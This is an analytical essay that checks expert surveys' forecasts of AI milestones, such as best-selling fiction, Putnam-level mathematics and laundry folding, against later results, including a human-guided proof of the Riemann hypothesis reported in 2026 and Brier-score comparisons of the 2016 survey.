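For mathematics, the forecasts from both surveys look much too late, so the one clear move to an earlier date brought the forecast closer to events. The record is mixed for tasks that AI had already done before the 2023 survey. By one set of verdicts, five dates moved towards the event and four moved away. Verdicts from early 2023 cannot show which survey was closer on the novel, the songs, the foot race or the laundry, because both surveys forecast later dates for those tasks.

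### What a demonstration can prove

A task counts as "feasible" if a leading lab could do it within a year, so one public demonstration is enough to show that a task is feasible. The demonstration also suggests that the task became feasible somewhat earlier, since the lab needed time to do the work.

The lack of a demonstration proves much less. In 2016, the median respondent gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best Angry Birds players within six years, but it had not done so by early 2023. The game may be harder than it looks, but it is at least as likely that no large lab was interested. Levermore (2023) graded all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey, counting only results that labs had made public, and warned that the total number of tasks achieved was probably too low for this reason.

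This makes it easier to show that a forecast was too late than that it was too early. Somebody doing the task before the forecast date shows that the forecast was too late, but the date can also pass without anybody trying. Most firm conclusions will come from areas where labs compete, such as mathematics and code. It may be a long time before anybody fairly tests whether AI can fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant.

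### Eight tasks against the record

The table's two forecast columns use different measures, so the difference between them doesn't show how far the forecasts moved. The 2022 column gives the median answers that Asterisk published, which leave out the half of the sample that was asked about fixed years. The 2023 column gives median dates from the aggregate forecast. Where Grace and colleagues printed no figure, the table gives a range read from their chart of 2023 dates. The fourth column shows whether the aggregate forecast moved earlier or later.

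| Task and the words that decide it | Median answer, 2022 | Median date, 2023 | Shift in median date | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 2032 | about 2030 | about six years earlier | Not met by February 2023 | Undecided |
| Song "indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist" | 2027 | 2028 or sooner | earlier | Not met by February 2023 | Undecided |
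| Song "good enough to reach the US Top 40", as a finished audio file | 2029 | by about 2030 | earlier | Not met by February 2023 | Undecided |
| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 2027 | 2030–2033 | earlier | AI's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Very likely feasible |
| "Beat the fastest human runners" over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2032 | 2030–2033 | earlier | Not met by February 2023 | Undecided |
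| Fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2027 | by about 2030 | later | Not met by February 2023 | Undecided |
| "Routinely and autonomously" prove publishable theorems, and think of them too | 2037 | 2045 | unclear | The Riemann proof | That proof does not meet the wording |
| Solve a long-standing open problem "without more input from humans" | not asked | 2050 | none | The Riemann proof | That proof does not meet the wording |

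The February 2023 verdicts are Levermore's. They are almost four years old and do not describe what AI can do in December 2026.

The exact wording matters because the short labels for these tasks often change their difficulty. Asterisk lists the laundry task as folding "as well as the best humans", but the survey requires only matching the median shop employee. Levermore's table describes the race as beating "a human", which a robot could do by outrunning an amateur, but the survey requires beating the fastest human runners.

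If a machine-written novel made the bestseller list, that would not quite show that AI could do the fiction task, because the book might sell for its novelty alone. The task also sets no limit on human editing, while most of the tasks added in 2023 rule out further human input. People could disagree about whether a heavily edited bestseller counts.

The rules for the songs are stricter. A Top 40 hit with machine-written lyrics and a human singer would not count, because the system has to produce the whole recording. The imitation has to fool experienced listeners, so a poll showing that the general public can't tell the difference would not settle the question.

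### The Riemann hypothesis

Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which the survey gives as examples of long-standing open problems.

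On a strict reading, the proof does not meet the task. The survey asks for a system that receives a list of open problems and solves one with no further human help. Claude did a lot of the work, but Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

The forecast still looks far too late. According to Grace and colleagues, researchers in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve such a problem alone, three years longer than they expected to wait for machines that outperform people at every task. Three years after the survey, AI had done a large part of the work on one of the hardest problems on the list. It had guidance, but this case doesn't show that the guidance was necessary. For 2050 to be about right, AI would have to take more than two decades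 to move from guided to unguided work.

The Riemann proof falls further short of the theorem-proving task, even though that task sounds easier. The task requires a system that comes up with theorems and proves them, both autonomously and routinely. Alpöge guided the work, one proof doesn't show that the system can do this routinely, and Bernhard Riemann had already supplied the statement in the nineteenth century. The 22-year forecast for this task is probably too long as well, though a single proof is weaker evidence here. Among respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing, the forecast barely changed between 2022 and 2023, so neither round was meaningfully more accurate.

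The Putnam contest is the clearest case of a better forecast. Its problems are hard for the best undergraduates, but they have known solutions and contestants solve them in a morning or an afternoon. A system that can outpace a professional mathematician on the Riemann hypothesis can very likely match the best entrants. This is a safe inference from a harder task, though not a contest result. The 2023 date was earlier than the 2022 date and therefore closer, but still at least three years too late.

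Experts surveyed more recently disagreed widely about this kind of problem. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. The more confident group may already have been proved right, 14 years before the deadline, depending on how much human help the question allows.

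### How the 2016 forecasts scored

The first survey's forecasts can be checked over a longer period. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) reports that ten of the 32 tasks had been achieved by February 2023, close to the total of about nine that respondents had expected. Deciding whether a task had been achieved took judgement, and Levermore gave a 90% interval of seven to 15 for the number achieved.

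Forecasts can match the total number of tasks that happened but be wrong about which ones, so the analysis also uses a Brier score. This is the average, over all tasks, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the task happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% for every task scores 0.25.

One version of the analysis gives 0.19 and the other 0.21, because Levermore reversed two verdicts after readers objected. StarCraft went from met to not met, since DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten almost all human players but not the very best. Levermore also changed the verdict on explaining a machine's game moves to met, partly because ChatGPT could explain its moves in chess and Scrabble. The total is therefore ten tasks met in both versions.

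The disputed verdicts on StarCraft and explaining game moves do not cancel out in the score. The method rounds each forecast down to the nearest probability for which respondents gave a date. The median respondent had expected a 50% chance of StarCraft within five years and a 90% chance within ten, so at the 5.5-year mark the forecast counts as 50% and adds 0.25 to the total whether or not the task was met. For explaining game moves, the 50% point was ten years away, so the forecast counts as 10%. It adds 0.01 if the task was not met and 0.81 if it was. Averaged over 32 tasks, that difference of 0.80 raises the score from 0.1875 to 0.2125, so the verdict on explaining game moves accounts for the whole gap.

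Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance, which also adds up to nine expected successes, would have scored about 0.22, compared with the researchers' 0.21. By that standard, the researchers' views on individual tasks added almost nothing. The comparison is a little unfair to them because rounding down turns many middling forecasts into 10%, which lowers their expected number of successes from nine to fewer than seven.

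The forecasts look better in a second comparison. When Levermore shuffled them among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so this single shuffle overstated the difference. The researchers had only a rough idea of which tasks AI would manage first.

Moving every date earlier would not have improved the 2016 forecasts. In the revised version, making every predicted wait 1.5 times shorter worsens the score to 0.29, and making every wait 1.5 times longer worsens it to 0.27. AI had moved faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The 2023 shift towards earlier dates for language and creative tasks was a step towards correcting this.

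### The objection to the 2022 round

The 2022 results made the good record of the 2016 forecasts look like luck. One reader of the scoring exercise called the 2022 forecasts "total garbage" because ChatGPT did several tasks within months that they had put about five years away.

Asterisk's judges decided that ChatGPT could do five of the survey's tasks: sorting long lists, explaining game moves, and answering three kinds of questions (factoid, open-ended, and those with no settled answer). In summer 2022, researchers' median forecasts for when AI would manage these tasks had ranged from about four to ten years away.

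The forecast for poker was worse. The researchers in 2022 expected AI to do the task in 2027, but an AI called Pluribus had already beaten top professionals at Texas hold 'em in 2019, and all three judges agreed that this met the task. The forecasts were just as far off for the ChatGPT tasks, which AI had not publicly done when the survey ran, so the errors can't all be due to people assuming that nobody would ask about something already done.

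Asterisk suggests that respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a problem's difficulty, more or less regardless of when they are asked. If they did only that, every forecast date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The median shift was three years, halfway between that and no change.

Nine tasks had happened earlier than the 2022 survey forecast and none later, but the lack of late tasks is weak evidence against the survey. Hardly any of its forecast dates had arrived by early 2023, so almost no forecast could have proved too early. The forecasts were still wrong about the tasks that AI had already done.

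The one direct reply conceded most of the point, agreeing that researchers seemed poorly informed about recent work outside their own specialities, though it noted that some forecast waits had become shorter since 2016. A more technical defence is that some of the tasks may not have been met. In the Python task, the system is supposed to be given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples. Language models have seen countless sorting programs in training, so AI had not met the task if "given" includes training data. If "given" refers only to what the system receives when someone asks it for the code, its training doesn't matter. Asterisk also counted the high-school essay as met in 2023, while Levermore did not.

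### Did the 2023 round correct the mistake?

The 2023 forecasts moved closer to what happened for only some tasks. An earlier date is closer to the truth for all nine tasks that Asterisk counted as done. The dates for five of them moved earlier in 2023: simple Python code, explaining game moves and the three question-answering tasks. The dates for the other four moved later: poker, the history essay, sorting images into unseen classes and sorting long lists. On Levermore's slightly different list of ten, six moved earlier, three moved later and one is unclear.

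The four forecasts that moved in the wrong direction are less foolish than they seem, because their dates were already early and had little room to move earlier. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the waits for all four got shorter, but by less than the time between the surveys, so the predicted dates still moved later.

The 2023 dates were closer but still too late. In October 2023, researchers had had access to ChatGPT for almost a year, yet their median date for explaining a machine's game moves was still around 2030 or later. Some of them may have applied a stricter standard than the judges, since the task covers any game that a machine plays well and requires explanations that feel complete. That explanation is less plausible for the poker forecast.

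### Later forecasts

The 2024 round should show whether the dates kept moving. On October 31, 2025, Grace described its results as "coming soon", and AI Impacts has since published them under a title that includes the words "sooner than we thought". That phrase refers to advanced AI as a whole, so it does not establish that the dates for narrow tasks moved earlier again. Forecasts for individual tasks can move differently from the overall forecast, as those for laundry and LEGO did in 2023.

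Forecasters have done better on shorter-range, more precise questions. AI Digest ran a survey in which people predicted AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, found that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks. These forecasts were easier to make because they looked one year ahead instead of 10 or 20, and easier to check because a benchmark produces a score, while people could disagree about whether a song would fool an experienced listener.
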